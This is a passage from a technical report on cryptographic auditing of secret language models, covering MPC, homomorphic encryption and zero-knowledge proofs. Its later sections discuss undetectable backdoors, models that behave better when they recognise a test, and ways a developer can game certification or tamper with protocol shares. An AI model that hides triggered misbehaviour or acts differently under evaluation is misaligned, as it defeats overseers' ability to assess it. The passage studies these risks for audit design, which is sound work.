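| SIGMA | 2 and a dealer | One A6000 graphics processor each, 9.4 gigabits per second | Llama 2, 7 billion | 23 seconds, plus 238 for keys | 12 GB, plus 255 GB of keys |
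| SIGMA | 2 and a dealer | As above | Llama 2, 13 billion | 38 seconds, plus 397 for keys | 19 GB, plus 419 GB of keys |
| PUMA | 3 | 20 gigabits per second | LLaMA, 7 billion | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB |
| BumbleBee | 2 | Ordinary processors | LLaMA, 7 billion | 832 seconds | 5.6 GB |

SIGMA is slower than PUMA on a model of the same size when the time to generate and send the keys is counted. Most of the extra time is spent sending the keys. For the larger model, the dealer generates them in 41 seconds, but sending them over the network takes almost six minutes.

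Gupta and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter model took 27 seconds with SIGMA and 0.37 seconds without protection, an overhead of 73 times. Including the keys raises this to about 700 times. The unprotected run was also slow by current standards. Rajore and colleagues needed only 0.053 seconds for 100 tokens without protection on an H100. SIGMA's total of 261 seconds for 128 tokens is nearly 5,000 times as long, though SIGMA ran on an older processor. TRUCE's figure of 12.3 seconds per passage must exclude key delivery, which would take about a minute even on the faster network that Rajore and colleagues used.

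A test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each no longer than 128 tokens, would take the 13-billion-parameter model five days and use up 419 terabytes of keys. FlashProve needs 2.6 hours to prove the same number of one-letter answers from a model with 400 billion parameters, but the developer sees every question. Written answers would take far longer with MPC. At PUMA's speed, a single 500-token answer would take almost 23 hours.

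SIGMA also slows down on long questions. When Gupta and colleagues lengthened the input to GPT-2 from 128 tokens to 1,024, its time rose from 1.5 to 21 seconds and its traffic from 0.8 to 16 gigabytes. It is also slow over long-distance links. At 305 megabits per second, with a delay like that of such a link, the 13-billion-parameter model took 8.3 minutes. Delivering the keys at that speed would take another three hours.

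SIGMA's results stay close to the original model's. On Lambada, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters scored 72.99% under SIGMA and 73.14% in ordinary floating point. However, the score is reliable only if the parties follow the protocol, because SIGMA, PUMA and BumbleBee all assume semi-honest behaviour.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since made MPC faster, but mostly on small models such as GPT-2 and BERT, an older type of language model with up to about 330 million parameters. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) handles many of SIGMA's nonlinear steps in the same way. One set of keys determines which interval a number falls in, and another supplies the coefficients of a simple polynomial for that interval. This made SIGMA 1.24 to 1.5 times faster and its keys 20 to 24% smaller. If the largest saving also applied to a model with 13 billion parameters, the keys for one question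 would still be about 318 gigabytes. FuseFSS normally assumes that the weights are public, so a developer with secret weights would have to secret-share those too. Ma and colleagues credit the 2025 system SHAFT with making softmax more stable and reducing the number of messages.

Much of the work in systems like BumbleBee is converting numbers between encrypted form and shares. *Breaking the Layer Barrier* (2025) merges neighbouring linear steps to reduce the number of conversions, which halves BumbleBee's traffic and makes it 1.8 times faster with graphics processors. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) halves the data in each conversion by packing two numbers into the real and imaginary parts of one complex number. On average, it was 2.1 times as fast as BumbleBee and 1.3 times as fast as the system in *Breaking the Layer Barrier*.

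In *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2025) noticed that a secure forward pass takes about as long for several tokens as for one. Their client therefore drafts several tokens with a public model, and the private model checks them all in one pass. An auditor could do the same with an open model on its own computer, without revealing anything to the developer. The speedup depends on how often the open model's tokens match what the secret model would have written.

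Mixture-of-experts models are attractive for MPC because each token uses only a small part of the network, but the choice of experts can reveal what the token is. In systems such as BumbleBee, the developer multiplies encrypted numbers by its own unencrypted weights, so it would see which expert's weights it was using. Running every expert and discarding the unwanted results would hide the choice but lose the saving in computation.

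*SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the developer select an expert without knowing which one. To choose the third of four experts, the developer receives an encrypted list (0, 0, 1, 0). The developer multiplies each expert's weights by the matching entry and adds up the results. The sum is an encrypted copy of the third expert's weights, and only this copy is used in the rest of the calculation. With this method, a model 63 times larger took only 15.2 times as long to run. CryptoMoE, another recent system, has run a mixture of experts with 16.4 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 2.8 billion.

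### No larger dense model since 2024

Das and colleagues tracked the largest dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) run under conventional cryptographic protection. The record rose from 340 million parameters in 2022 to 7 billion in 2023, then to 13 billion with SIGMA in 2024. That record still stood in July 2026, when Das and colleagues finished collecting papers. A system called FLUTE has handled 70 billion parameters, but only by encrypting part of the computation. The largest public models have more than a trillion.

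It is hard to say which system is best, even among the small ones. Of the 1,891 possible pairs among the 62 systems in the survey, only one has results reported under the same conditions. In that pair, one team had rebuilt the other's system, and even then the two teams disagree about which steps the total time should include. In the other pairs, conditions such as the type of model, the number of parties, the network, and whether the reported time includes preparation either differed or were not described in enough detail. The published speedups are therefore poor evidence of how much faster a particular audit would be.

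Das and colleagues also estimated the resources these methods would need for larger models. When a paper gave results for several model sizes, they fitted a curve of the form resource use ∝ *P*^*β*, where *P* is the number of parameters. For the size of SIGMA's keys, *β* is 0.72. A model with 70 billion parameters is 5.4 times as large as one with 13 billion, so its keys would be about 3.4 times as large (5.4^0.72), or 1.4 terabytes. For systems with only one large-model result, they assumed a value of *β* based on how the computation grows.

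| System | Time per token, 70 billion | Data exchanged, 70 billion | Time per token, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA, without preparing keys | 115 seconds | 58 GB | 6.4 minutes |
| PUMA | 27 minutes | 21 GB | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee | 2.3 hours | 18 GB | 13 hours |

A 70-billion-parameter model ordinarily takes tens of milliseconds per token. The projected times are thousands to hundreds of thousands of times longer. They are extrapolations, but Das and colleagues found that other plausible values of *β* did not change the order of magnitude.

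### Keys, bandwidth and batches

Key preparation removes most of SIGMA's advantage at this scale. Delivering 1.4 terabytes of keys at 9.4 gigabits per second takes about 20 minutes, so the time per token including delivery would be close to PUMA's. An auditor can reduce the wait by having the dealer prepare the keys weeks ahead, since they depend on neither the questions nor the weights, but storing the keys for 1,000 questions would take 1.4 petabytes.

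Bandwidth limits how fast the computation can run, even with faster processors. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, sending the data for a single token from a 70-billion-parameter model would take 24 to 77 minutes. The auditor and the developer could avoid this delay by placing their machines in the same building and connecting them with a fast cable, as long as each kept control of its own machine.

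Some of the better projections also depend on batching. NEXUS, which uses only homomorphic encryption, would take about 7.6 minutes per token for a model with 70 billion parameters if it processed 32 questions together. A single question would take around four hours per token. This is a serious obstacle for a chatbot, whose users expect an immediate reply, but an auditor usually has enough questions to fill the batches. A test with 1,000 one-letter answers would take a little over five days on NEXUS's four A100 graphics processors.

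## Themis and homomorphic encryption: running Llama 3 on encrypted questions

In MPC, the parties have to exchange messages throughout the run. With fully homomorphic encryption alone, the auditor can send its questions, disconnect and collect the answers later, which hybrids such as BumbleBee don't allow. Themis, from Fan, Chen and colleagues' *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026), runs the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 this way. It takes about six minutes to process a 128-token prompt on one graphics processor.

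In an audit, the auditor would keep the secret key, and the developer would run the model, with unencrypted weights, on the auditor's encrypted questions. The auditor also has to send evaluation keys, which let the developer compute on encrypted data without reading it. These keys take up 10 to 50 gigabytes, according to Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) in *Cerium*.

In Themis, the auditor turns each question into vectors before encrypting it, which requires a copy of the table that gives each token its vector. Sharing this table is harmless for an open model like Llama 3, but other developers may want to hide it because it is part of the model's weights. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) describes an alternative for tokens the model has just generated, and the same method would also work for the question. An encrypted list of 0s with a single 1 represents the token, and the developer multiplies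 this list by the table to get the token's encrypted vector.

### How CKKS calculates on encrypted numbers

Themis uses CKKS, an encryption scheme for approximate arithmetic. In a toy version, the secret key is 7, all calculations are modulo ten million, and the scale is 100. To encrypt the number 3, the auditor encodes it as 300, adds a small random error such as 2, and draws a random number such as 512,000. The ciphertext is a pair of numbers, of which the first is 512,000 and the second is 302 − 7 × 512,000, or 6,416,302 modulo ten million. To decrypt it, the auditor adds 7 × 512,000 to the second number and gets 302, which stands for 3.02.

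The error makes the result slightly wrong, but without it, anyone who knew the number inside a ciphertext could solve for the key. Themis uses polynomials with 65,536 coefficients in place of the single numbers.

To add two ciphertexts, the developer adds their first numbers together and their second numbers together. To multiply this ciphertext by a weight of 0.5, encoded as 50, the developer multiplies both numbers by 50 and gets 5,600,000 and 815,100. These decrypt to 15,100, at a scale of 10,000. To restore the scale to 100, the developer divides both numbers and the modulus by 100. The ciphertext is now 56,000 and 8,151 modulo 100,000, and it decrypts to 151, or 1.51.

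Each multiplication therefore uses up part of the modulus. When too little is left for another, the developer must refresh the ciphertext, a step called bootstrapping. The developer first treats the pair as if the modulus were still ten million. The pair then decrypts to 400,151, which is the correct 151 plus four times the smaller modulus. The developer removes this multiple, without learning that it is four, by applying a polynomial that approximates a repeating wave. This takes many multiplications, so the original modulus must be large enough for these too. In Yu, Soto and colleagues' *Cachemir* (2026), bootstrapping takes 15 multiplications in a row and leaves room for 13 more.

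Jayashankar and colleagues count 5,890 bootstraps in one run of Llama 3 on 128 tokens. A single bootstrap takes 19.5 milliseconds on an H100, so all 5,890 would take about 115 of the run's 370 seconds.

CKKS makes up for some of this by packing many numbers into one ciphertext. Each Themis ciphertext has 32,768 positions, called slots. Llama 3 represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers, so one ciphertext can hold the vectors of eight tokens. Additions and multiplications act on all the slots at once, and rotation shifts the values by a chosen number of slots.

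With these three operations, the developer can multiply a vector by a matrix. Suppose the encrypted vector is (5, 6) and the matrix is [[1, 2], [3, 4]]. The developer multiplies the vector by the matrix's main diagonal, (1, 4), and gets (5, 24). It then rotates the vector to (6, 5), multiplies it by the other diagonal, (2, 3), and gets (12, 15). The sum is (17, 39), the correct product.

### Turning the network into polynomials

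The developer has to replace every exponential, division and square root with a polynomial that approximates it over a limited interval. For instance, *x*/2 + *x*²/4 − *x*⁴/48 approximates SiLU near zero. At *x* = 1 it gives 0.729, close to the true value of 0.731, but at *x* = 10 it gives about −178 instead of 10.

To find the intervals, Fan and colleagues run the unencrypted model on ordinary text and record the smallest and largest input to each nonlinear step in each layer. They widen each range by a factor of 1.2 and search for the lowest-degree polynomial that keeps the error within a set limit. Under a standard bound, the necessary degree is proportional to the length of the interval. If nearly all inputs lie between −5 and 5 but one reaches 50, the interval becomes ten times as long, and the degree may have to rise just as much. Every slot goes through the same polynomial, so one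 outlier slows the calculation for all of them. Park, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* that large values also make bootstrapping less precise.

Language models produce two kinds of outlier. Some features are large for most tokens, and rotating the model's vectors, as in Sable, spreads them out. The first tokens of a text can also produce extreme values because later tokens attend heavily to them. Park and colleagues put a fixed public prefix before the question to absorb this attention. The prefix doesn't depend on the question, so the developer can process it in advance without encryption.

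Softmax needs an extra step because its exponentials cover a wide range. Themis halves the scores repeatedly, calculates softmax on the smaller scores, and then undoes each halving by squaring the outputs and dividing each square by the sum of the squares. For example, halving scores of 0 and −2 once gives 0 and −1, whose softmax outputs are 0.731 and 0.269. Their squares are 0.534 and 0.072, and dividing these by their sum gives 0.881 and 0.119, the softmax outputs for 0 and −2. Most layers need two halvings, and the last needs five.

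Normalization uses the highest-degree polynomials, averaging about degree 250 for the first normalization in each layer. Evaluating one takes only about eight multiplications in a row, because repeated squaring gives *x*², *x*⁴, *x*⁸ and so on. SiLU needs much less precision than earlier work had used. Fan and colleagues reduced the average degree of its polynomials from 64 to 23 after adding random errors to the model and measuring how much its predictions worsened.

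These polynomials add to the fidelity gap. When Fan and colleagues ran them without encryption, perplexity rose from 12.67 to 12.79 on a sample of 1,016 tokens. The paper leaves the perplexity for the encrypted run blank, although three encrypted runs of one prompt all gave the expected next token. *Cachemir* reports no change in perplexity with its own, more precise polynomials, also measured without encryption.

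Average accuracy can hide large errors on unusual prompts. If an input falls outside the polynomial's interval, the result may be very wrong, and the error then spreads through the later layers. The developer cannot see the encrypted value, so cannot correct it. Fan and colleagues found that encyclopedia articles and web pages produced values of similar size, but an audit may use computer code, rare languages or strange character strings that trigger unwanted behavior. Jayashankar and colleagues leave such inputs for future work. An auditor could give the developer sample prompts similar to the test prompts for calibration, and keep the test prompts secret.

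### Themis and faster successors

Themis's main improvement concerns the weights. Although these are not encrypted, the developer has to encode them as polynomials that match the ciphertexts, which makes them far larger. Jayashankar and colleagues calculate that Llama 3's encoded weights would fill 112 terabytes. Their system, Cerium, compresses them to 982 gigabytes by exploiting repeated patterns.

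Fan and colleagues first tried the layout of THOR, a system designed for the much smaller BERT. With that layout, each layer needed 425,984 encoded pieces of the weights, and encoding them during the run accounted for most of the time spent on matrix products. Themis arranges the slots so that the developer can use each encoded piece for several ciphertexts. In the first layer, this cut the time for preparing weights from 30 seconds to one second. Themis also keeps the attention scores in an order that softmax and the next matrix product can use directly. The full run took 366.4 seconds on one H100, compared with 1,651.9 seconds for THOR's layout, and used 58.9 GiB of the GPU's memory.

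*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is faster still. It automatically divides an encrypted calculation among several graphics processors. It ran BERT-base in 8.1 seconds on eight RTX 5090s, compared with the 602 seconds reported in *THOR* on one A100.

The table compares the systems on Llama 3 with 128 encrypted tokens. The last column divides the total processor time by Jayashankar and colleagues' time for an ordinary run, which is about 0.03 seconds on an H100 and 0.02 on a B200.

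| System | Processors | Time | Processor time compared with an ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|
| THOR's layout | One H100 | 1,651.9 seconds | 55,000 times |
| Cerium | One H100 | 370 seconds | 12,000 times |
| Themis | One H100 | 366.4 seconds | 12,000 times |
| TurboFHE | One H100 | 94.5 seconds | 3,200 times |
| TurboFHE | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds | 6,700 times |
| Cerium | Eight B200s | 43 seconds | 17,000 times |

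TurboFHE's lead over Cerium on a single processor comes mostly from how it expresses the model, a method it takes from Park and colleagues. When You and colleagues ran Cerium's version of Llama 3 on both systems, using one H100, the times were almost equal.

TurboFHE answers a question only 3.7 times as fast on eight processors as on one. A chatbot's user might value the shorter wait, but an auditor with 1,000 questions would do better to give each processor its own question. On eight H100s, the test would take about 3.3 hours instead of the seven needed when all eight share each question, provided the computer could supply the weights to all of them at once. These times cover one token per answer.

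### Writing an answer token by token

When a model writes a longer answer, it normally caches the keys and values of earlier tokens so that each new token takes little work. Older encrypted systems could not extend such a cache efficiently. *Cachemir* arranges the encrypted keys and values so that the developer can append new ones with little computation. It also fills the ciphertexts with several copies of the new token's vector, since a single copy would leave most slots empty.

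With these changes, Llama 3 takes an estimated 1.61 minutes per token on one A100. Yu and colleagues calculated this by adding up the timings of separate operations. Bootstrapping accounts for 59% of the time. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take over 13 hours.

*ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes generation 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast as Cachemir by running some steps in a second encryption scheme, TFHE. In its basic form, TFHE encrypts one number at a time, but its bootstrapping can look up a table entry while it refreshes the ciphertext. That suits the division in softmax, which involves only one sum per row, while CKKS is better for the many exponentials. For a row of 1,024 scores, softmax takes 44.1 seconds in CKKS alone, 57.9 in TFHE alone and 22.2 with the two combined this way.

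The start-up Belfort has since gone much further. On 30 November 2026, it announced in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026) that it could run Llama 3.1 8B on encrypted data at two tokens per second. *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the system uses CKKS on eight B200 GPUs and chooses each next token under encryption, so the user's computer doesn't have to take part. Belfort's *Current limitations* gives a maximum of 128 tokens for the prompt and 513 for the prompt and answer together. At two tokens per second, the longest answer to a 128-token prompt would take a little over three minutes.

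Le Fil IA's *Belfort Labs dévoile Bel-0, un prototype de chatbot chiffré* (2026), which summarizes a *Wired* article, puts Bel-0's cost at over 600 times that of an ordinary language model and its speed at about one-seventieth. Eight processors at one-seventieth of the speed would use 560 times the processor time, which is close to the reported cost ratio, so the comparison is probably with an ordinary processor that serves one person. Commercial services handle many requests at once, and if the ordinary processor served 20 people at the same speed, the ratio would be about 11,000. The public demonstration keeps its single key on Belfort's server, so the company could decrypt the conversations. In an audit, the auditor would have to hold the key.

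### Special-purpose chips

Several research groups have designed chips for homomorphic encryption, but the best-known speeds come from simulations. Jayashankar and colleagues compared Cerium on eight B200s with three such designs. It matched CraterLake, came within a factor of 2.3 of ARK and was 4.4 times slower than Cinnamon, which uses several chips. None of the three designs can run Llama 3, because it needs more memory than they have and they cannot fetch weights from a host computer during the run.

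A Chinese team has developed a chip that computes on data while reading it from memory. 田 (2026), in *长安链”攻克同态加密计算加速芯片关键技术*, reports that the chip is more than ten times as efficient as existing benchmark systems. The reported uses are database queries and credit scoring. Even if the full gain applied to language models, Themis would still need about 1,200 times the processor time of an ordinary run.

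For small models, software may be a bigger obstacle than speed. HEIR, a Google compiler, converts ordinary trained models into programs that run on encrypted data. *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026) describes four small working examples.

### Checking what the developer computed

Themis, Cerium and Cachemir all assume that the developer follows the protocol, so their results provide no evidence of which model the developer ran. Verifiable FHE would add a proof that the developer performed the agreed operations on the ciphertexts, but it is far from ready for language models.

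The encrypted calculation is hard to prove because it is thousands of times larger than the original. *Northstar* (2026) reports that one general-purpose method takes nearly half an hour to prove a single TFHE bootstrap. At that rate, proving the 5,890 bootstraps in a run of Llama 3 would take about four months, and each of those bootstraps is a much larger calculation than a TFHE bootstrap because it refreshes a whole packed ciphertext. A faster protocol for CKKS uses sumcheck and lookups but does not cover bootstrapping. Other researchers compute the proof under encryption, but *Northstar* notes that this leaks at least one bit of the secret data. *Batch, Pack, and Prove* (2026) continues the work on more efficient proofs for CKKS.

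Until such proofs exist, the auditor could combine an encrypted test with ordinary zero-knowledge proofs. The developer commits to its weights and then answers 1,000 encrypted questions. The auditor reveals 50 of them, chosen at random, and keeps the other 950 secret. The developer then proves how the committed model answers those 50. It can't use the committed model for only those questions, because it doesn't know in advance which ones the auditor will reveal. If a substitute model answered 10% of the questions differently, there is only about a 0.5% chance that none of the differing answers would be among the 50.

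The encrypted and proved versions round differently, so the auditor must know how often their outputs normally differ. This spot check can also miss rare differences.

### What decrypted results and returned ciphertexts can reveal

A developer that disputes a bad score may ask to see the decrypted results. With CKKS, sharing the exact values is dangerous because they still contain the small error that protects the key. In the toy example, suppose the auditor reveals that the first ciphertext decrypts to 302. The developer subtracts 6,416,302 from 302, gets 3,584,000 modulo ten million, and divides by 512,000 to find the key, 7. With the key, it could read every encrypted question it had stored.

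The auditor should therefore add enough random noise to hide the error before sharing any numbers. Both *Batch, Pack, and Prove* and *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (2026) cite earlier work on recovering keys when the added noise is too small to hide the worst-case error. Publishing only the final score reveals much less, but the auditor's behaviour can still leak information about the key. A malicious developer could alter a ciphertext so that it decrypts to nonsense only if a guess about the key is right, then wait to see whether the auditor asks for a repeat.

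Information can also leak from the developer to the auditor. The developer never sends its weights, but the ciphertexts it returns may carry traces of them. In the toy example, the auditor sent 512,000 and got back 56,000 modulo 100,000. It can try different weights until one turns the first number into the second, and so find the 50 that stands for 0.5. A full network mixes billions of weights, which makes this much harder, but CKKS alone does not rule it out because it protects only the auditor's data.

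Themis treats the weights as public. Yu and colleagues intend Cachemir to keep them secret, but base its security only on the security of CKKS. A developer with valuable weights should add a fresh encryption of zero, with a large random error, to each ciphertext before returning it. This changes the random-looking parts of the ciphertext and hides the traces of the weights in its error, but makes the answer slightly less precise.

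## What a passed audit says about the model in use

Cryptography can help establish that a particular secret model scored *v* on a particular test, but customers and regulators usually want to know how the model behaves when people use it. To infer that from the score, the auditor needs a test that is independent of the model and has enough questions, evidence that the developer serves the model it submitted, and some reason to think that the model has no misbehaviour that appears only in rare situations. Cryptography helps most with showing that the served model is the tested one, and least with ruling out rare misbehaviour.

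### Why the commitment must come first

Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model, each of which answers 85% of a certain kind of question correctly in the long run. It scores them all on a public test of 1,000 such questions. Luck gives the scores a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so the best of the 100 will typically score almost 88%. The developer could commit to that version and produce a valid proof of its score, but the model would still get only 85% of new questions right.

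A dishonest developer can do much worse than this. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, by Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, shows that a model can score over 99% in a cryptographic audit and under 30% on fresh data from the same distribution. The proof's soundness doesn't prevent this, because it covers only the committed weights and the data named in the statement.

The auditor can prevent the developer from fitting the weights to the test by drawing the questions only after receiving the commitment to the weights, as in zkLLMPoT. Because the commitment is binding, the weights cannot depend on the questions, so the score is a fair estimate of how the model would do on similar questions. This doesn't work with a public test, or with a reused test if the developer learned much of it in an earlier audit.

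Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Some papers don't specify when the auditor reveals the data, or they suggest using public datasets. Others assume that the developer's model or training data can be trusted. FairProof and OATH are among the three schemes not found vulnerable. Repairing a scheme may require no new cryptography. In a 2020 system that proves the accuracy of decision trees, the auditor only needs to draw the data after the commitment.

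### Secure certification

Luck and colleagues define security by how the model behaves on the whole distribution from which the questions come. The auditor wants a property *F*, for example that the model errs in at most 10% of cases. Since the auditor can check only a sample, the definition also uses a slightly weaker property *F′*, for example an error rate of at most 14%. Besides a binding commitment and zero knowledge, a secure protocol needs two things:

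- Completeness: a model with property *F* passes, except with a small probability.
- Relaxed soundness: a model that lacks even *F′* fails with high probability, whatever the developer does.

Earlier work required soundness only for the dataset used in the audit. In the paper's template for a secure protocol, commit-sample-prove, the developer commits to the model, the auditor draws *n* independent samples from the distribution, and the developer proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes on them. The template works with any standard commitment scheme and zero-knowledge proof.

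To audit accuracy, the auditor chooses a target error rate *t* and a margin *δ*, and passes the model if its error rate on *n* samples is at most *t* + *δ*. The audit fails a model whose true error rate is at most *t*, or passes one whose true error rate is above *t* + 2*δ*, with probability at most 2*e*^(−2*nδ*²). With *t* = 10%, *δ* = 2% and 10,000 samples, the pass mark is 12% errors, and a model with a true error rate above 14% passes less than once in a thousand audits. Halving the margin to 1% requires 40,000 samples for the same bound.

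Once the developer has seen the questions, the auditor needs new ones for the next audit. At Sable's price of 6.4 cents per text, proving 10,000 answers costs $640, so writing the questions could easily cost more than proving the answers. Luck and colleagues mention that the auditor could instead hide the questions with MPC or audit continuously on users' own queries.

Even if the questions are hidden, a developer that fails can submit another model. If each unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing, a developer that submits 20 has a 64% chance of passing at least once. The auditor should limit the number of attempts or make each audit harder to pass.

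The guarantee also applies only to the distribution that the auditor sampled. A developer may legitimately train on similar questions, since a model that does well on new ones has the measured ability. But if all the questions follow a few templates, the result is weak evidence of how the model will do on other questions on the same subject. This audit method doesn't work for properties that the auditor cannot measure on a sample, such as whether the model was trained with differential privacy.

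### How many samples a low failure rate requires

Safety audits often look for failures that should almost never happen, such as giving instructions for making a weapon. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of prompts, the probability that *n* independent samples contain no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At *p* = 1%, this falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299, so an auditor who sees no failures in that many fresh samples can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. For other small rates, the auditor needs about 3/*p* samples, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

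The table gives the proving cost on one graphics processor. For Sable, it uses the 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents that Solberg reports for a 4,096-token text and a model with 32 billion parameters. For FlashProve, it assumes one-token answers from Llama 4 Maverick, at 9.2 seconds each.

| Failure rate to rule out | Samples without a failure | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | $19, 7.7 hours | 46 minutes |
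| 0.1% | 2,995 | $192, 3.2 days | 7.7 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $1,917, 32 days | 3.2 days |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | $19,173, 321 days | 32 days |

A leading developer could afford even the largest of these tests, because many processors can share the work. But a developer that keeps its weights closed would have to use FlashProve, because Sable does not hide the weights. The largest test would use less than 2% of the batches that one FlashProve commitment allows.

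Written answers are harder for FlashProve to prove, because by default it needs a window for each token. One H100 would take about 16 days to prove 300 answers of 500 tokens each, and about 44 years to prove 300,000.

If one sample fails, the auditor needs about 473 samples in total to support a failure rate below 1%, instead of the 299 needed when none fail. The samples must also be independent, so 300 prompts that rephrase the same 30 requests are much weaker evidence than 300 separate requests.

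With a failure rate below 1%, a service that answers a million such requests a day could still fail up to 10,000 times a day. With a rate below 1 in 100,000, it could fail up to ten times. These figures apply to users whose requests resemble the auditor's sample. Someone who keeps rewording a request until the model fails may succeed much more often than the rate the auditor measured, because their prompts aren't drawn at random.

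### Linking the audited model to the served one

After a successful audit, the auditor can sign the commitment. The developer then sends each customer a proof of inference, which shows that the model behind the signed commitment produced the answer. A developer that switched to an untested model could no longer make valid proofs. The proofs also protect against other parties. Anthropic's examples are a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money and an attacker who tampers with the reply on its way to the user.

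A proof in Song's system takes about 100 times as long as the run, so proving every answer would make the service much more expensive. Song instead considers having the provider commit to a record of every response and prove a random 1% of them, which would roughly double the total computation. If each proof reliably exposed a substituted model, a provider that used one for a single answer would escape detection 99% of the time, and a provider that used one for 300 answers would escape about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

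If the auditor certified an integer model, the developer must also serve that model, unless the proofs cover floating-point runs, as Song's do. Even then, a commitment to the weights leaves out much of what determines an answer. *VeriLLM* (2025) points out that providers may lower numerical precision, compress the stored keys and values, or modify the prompt without disclosing these changes, which can alter the output. A system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider adds to every conversation, can make a cautious assistant much less cautious without changing any weights. According to Song, earlier provers such as FlashProve do not support hidden prompts or hidden reasoning.

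Song's design commits to the whole configuration, including the weights, number formats, hidden prompts, and rules for choosing tokens and ending a reply. The customer also supplies a random number, so the provider can't reuse an old reply. In a test on a model with 600 million parameters, the verifier accepted the honest run and rejected all 13 dishonest ones, including runs with a changed system prompt, skipped layers, compressed weights and a shortened context.

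A commitment to a hidden prompt proves only that the prompt has stayed the same. To learn how the prompt affects the model's behaviour, the auditor has to test the complete configuration, including the prompt. Companies that build products on the model add their own instructions, and one audit cannot cover every combination.

When a model uses tools, a proof can show how it responded to a web page or a database result, but Song excludes the truth of that material from the guarantee. A model that passed a test of fixed questions may also behave differently when it reads a web page containing malicious instructions.

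Many services also use a separate filter to block dangerous requests or answers. Song's first version doesn't cover these filters, although a developer could commit to one as a second model. Without that commitment, a developer could pass the audit with a strict filter and relax it the next day. If the auditor tests the model without its filter, the score may make the service look more dangerous than it is.

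Fine-tuning changes the weights, so new answers no longer match the signed commitment. Customers can detect the change, but they have no audit result for the new model. A proof of fine-tuning, such as zkLoRA's, could show that the new weights came from the certified ones through a stated training process. But it would not show that the new model still refuses the requests the old one refused, so the auditor would have to repeat the test.

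Such changes are frequent. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions change. A signed commitment does this for the weights, because proofs for a changed model won't verify against it. For the rest of the service, Brundage and colleagues propose automated monitoring, extra reviews after major changes and periodic in-depth audits.

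They also warn against judging a company's safety from one component tested in isolation. A model can cause harm inside the company before any customer uses it, for example if someone steals it or it makes errors in important internal work. Proofs sent to customers do not cover internal use.

### Behaviour that appears only on rare triggers

Random sampling is unlikely to find behaviour that depends on a specific trigger. Suppose a model behaves well unless the prompt contains a particular string of eight random letters. There are about 209 billion such strings. If each of 300,000 test prompts contained a different one, the chance of including the trigger would be about 1 in 700,000. The auditor could correctly report a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, but anyone who knew the string could make the model misbehave every time.

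A hidden trigger in a model is called a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can add to any model a backdoor that nobody can detect by querying it, and that for some training methods the backdoor remains undetectable even to someone with the weights and training data.

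A zero-knowledge audit deliberately hides the weights, which puts the auditor in the weaker of these two positions. The auditor sees only the proved answers or a score, so the result on query access applies directly. Access to the weights would help the auditor detect cruder backdoors, but it would not rule out every backdoor.

Later proofs of training partly address this problem. In one of the 2022 constructions, the developer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and inserts the backdoor by manipulating only the random numbers. ZkAudit and Confidential-DPproof already take some of this randomness out of the developer's control. A proof that did this for all the randomness, including the starting weights, would prevent the developer from using that method. The developer could still plant a backdoor through the training data, and nobody can yet prove the full training of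 a large language model.

For small networks, PANDA's proofs cover more than a finite list of test inputs, because each proof applies to every change to an input within a small permitted amount. The proofs don't cover a trigger that changes the input by more than that amount.

A model may also misbehave selectively without anyone having planned it. For example, it might recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Fresh questions don't prevent this if they still look like a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this awareness among the limitations of the company's own safety assessment and notes that it may be more common than the company believes. The report adds that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

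A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The auditor can reduce this risk by sampling real conversations, much as OATH samples a bank's past decisions. The model gave those answers before anyone selected them for the audit, so it had no test to recognise. Users would have to agree to let the auditor read their conversations, or the developer would have to prove the score without revealing the text. The auditor also cannot learn from past conversations how the model would behave in a situation that has not yet occurred.

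## Who must be trusted in each kind of audit

Even when the questions are fresh, an audit result depends on assumptions about the people involved and the programs they used. A zero-knowledge proof is designed to work even if the developer cheats in any way it can. Most systems that keep the questions secret instead assume that everyone follows the protocol. Of the 62 private-inference systems that Das and colleagues surveyed, 55 assume semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn secrets. Four withstand malicious parties, and the assumptions of the other three are unclear.

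### Why a regulator needs more protection than a hospital

The semi-honest assumption is reasonable for a hospital that pays a cloud company to read its scans. The hospital's main worry is that the company might look at the scans or lose them to a hacker. It has less reason to expect false results, because the company earns its money from accurate ones and doctors would eventually notice errors. The assumption is harder to justify when a regulator examines a developer, because the developer gains from a wrong but favourable result and the regulator may have no other way to check it.

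Cheating in a semi-honest protocol can be easy. Suppose the auditor and the developer run a 1,000-question test under MPC and reveal only the number of correct answers, which is 850. The auditor holds the share 3,200 and the developer holds 7,657, which add up to 850 modulo 10,007. The developer can raise the score to 900 by sending 7,707 instead, without knowing any of the questions.

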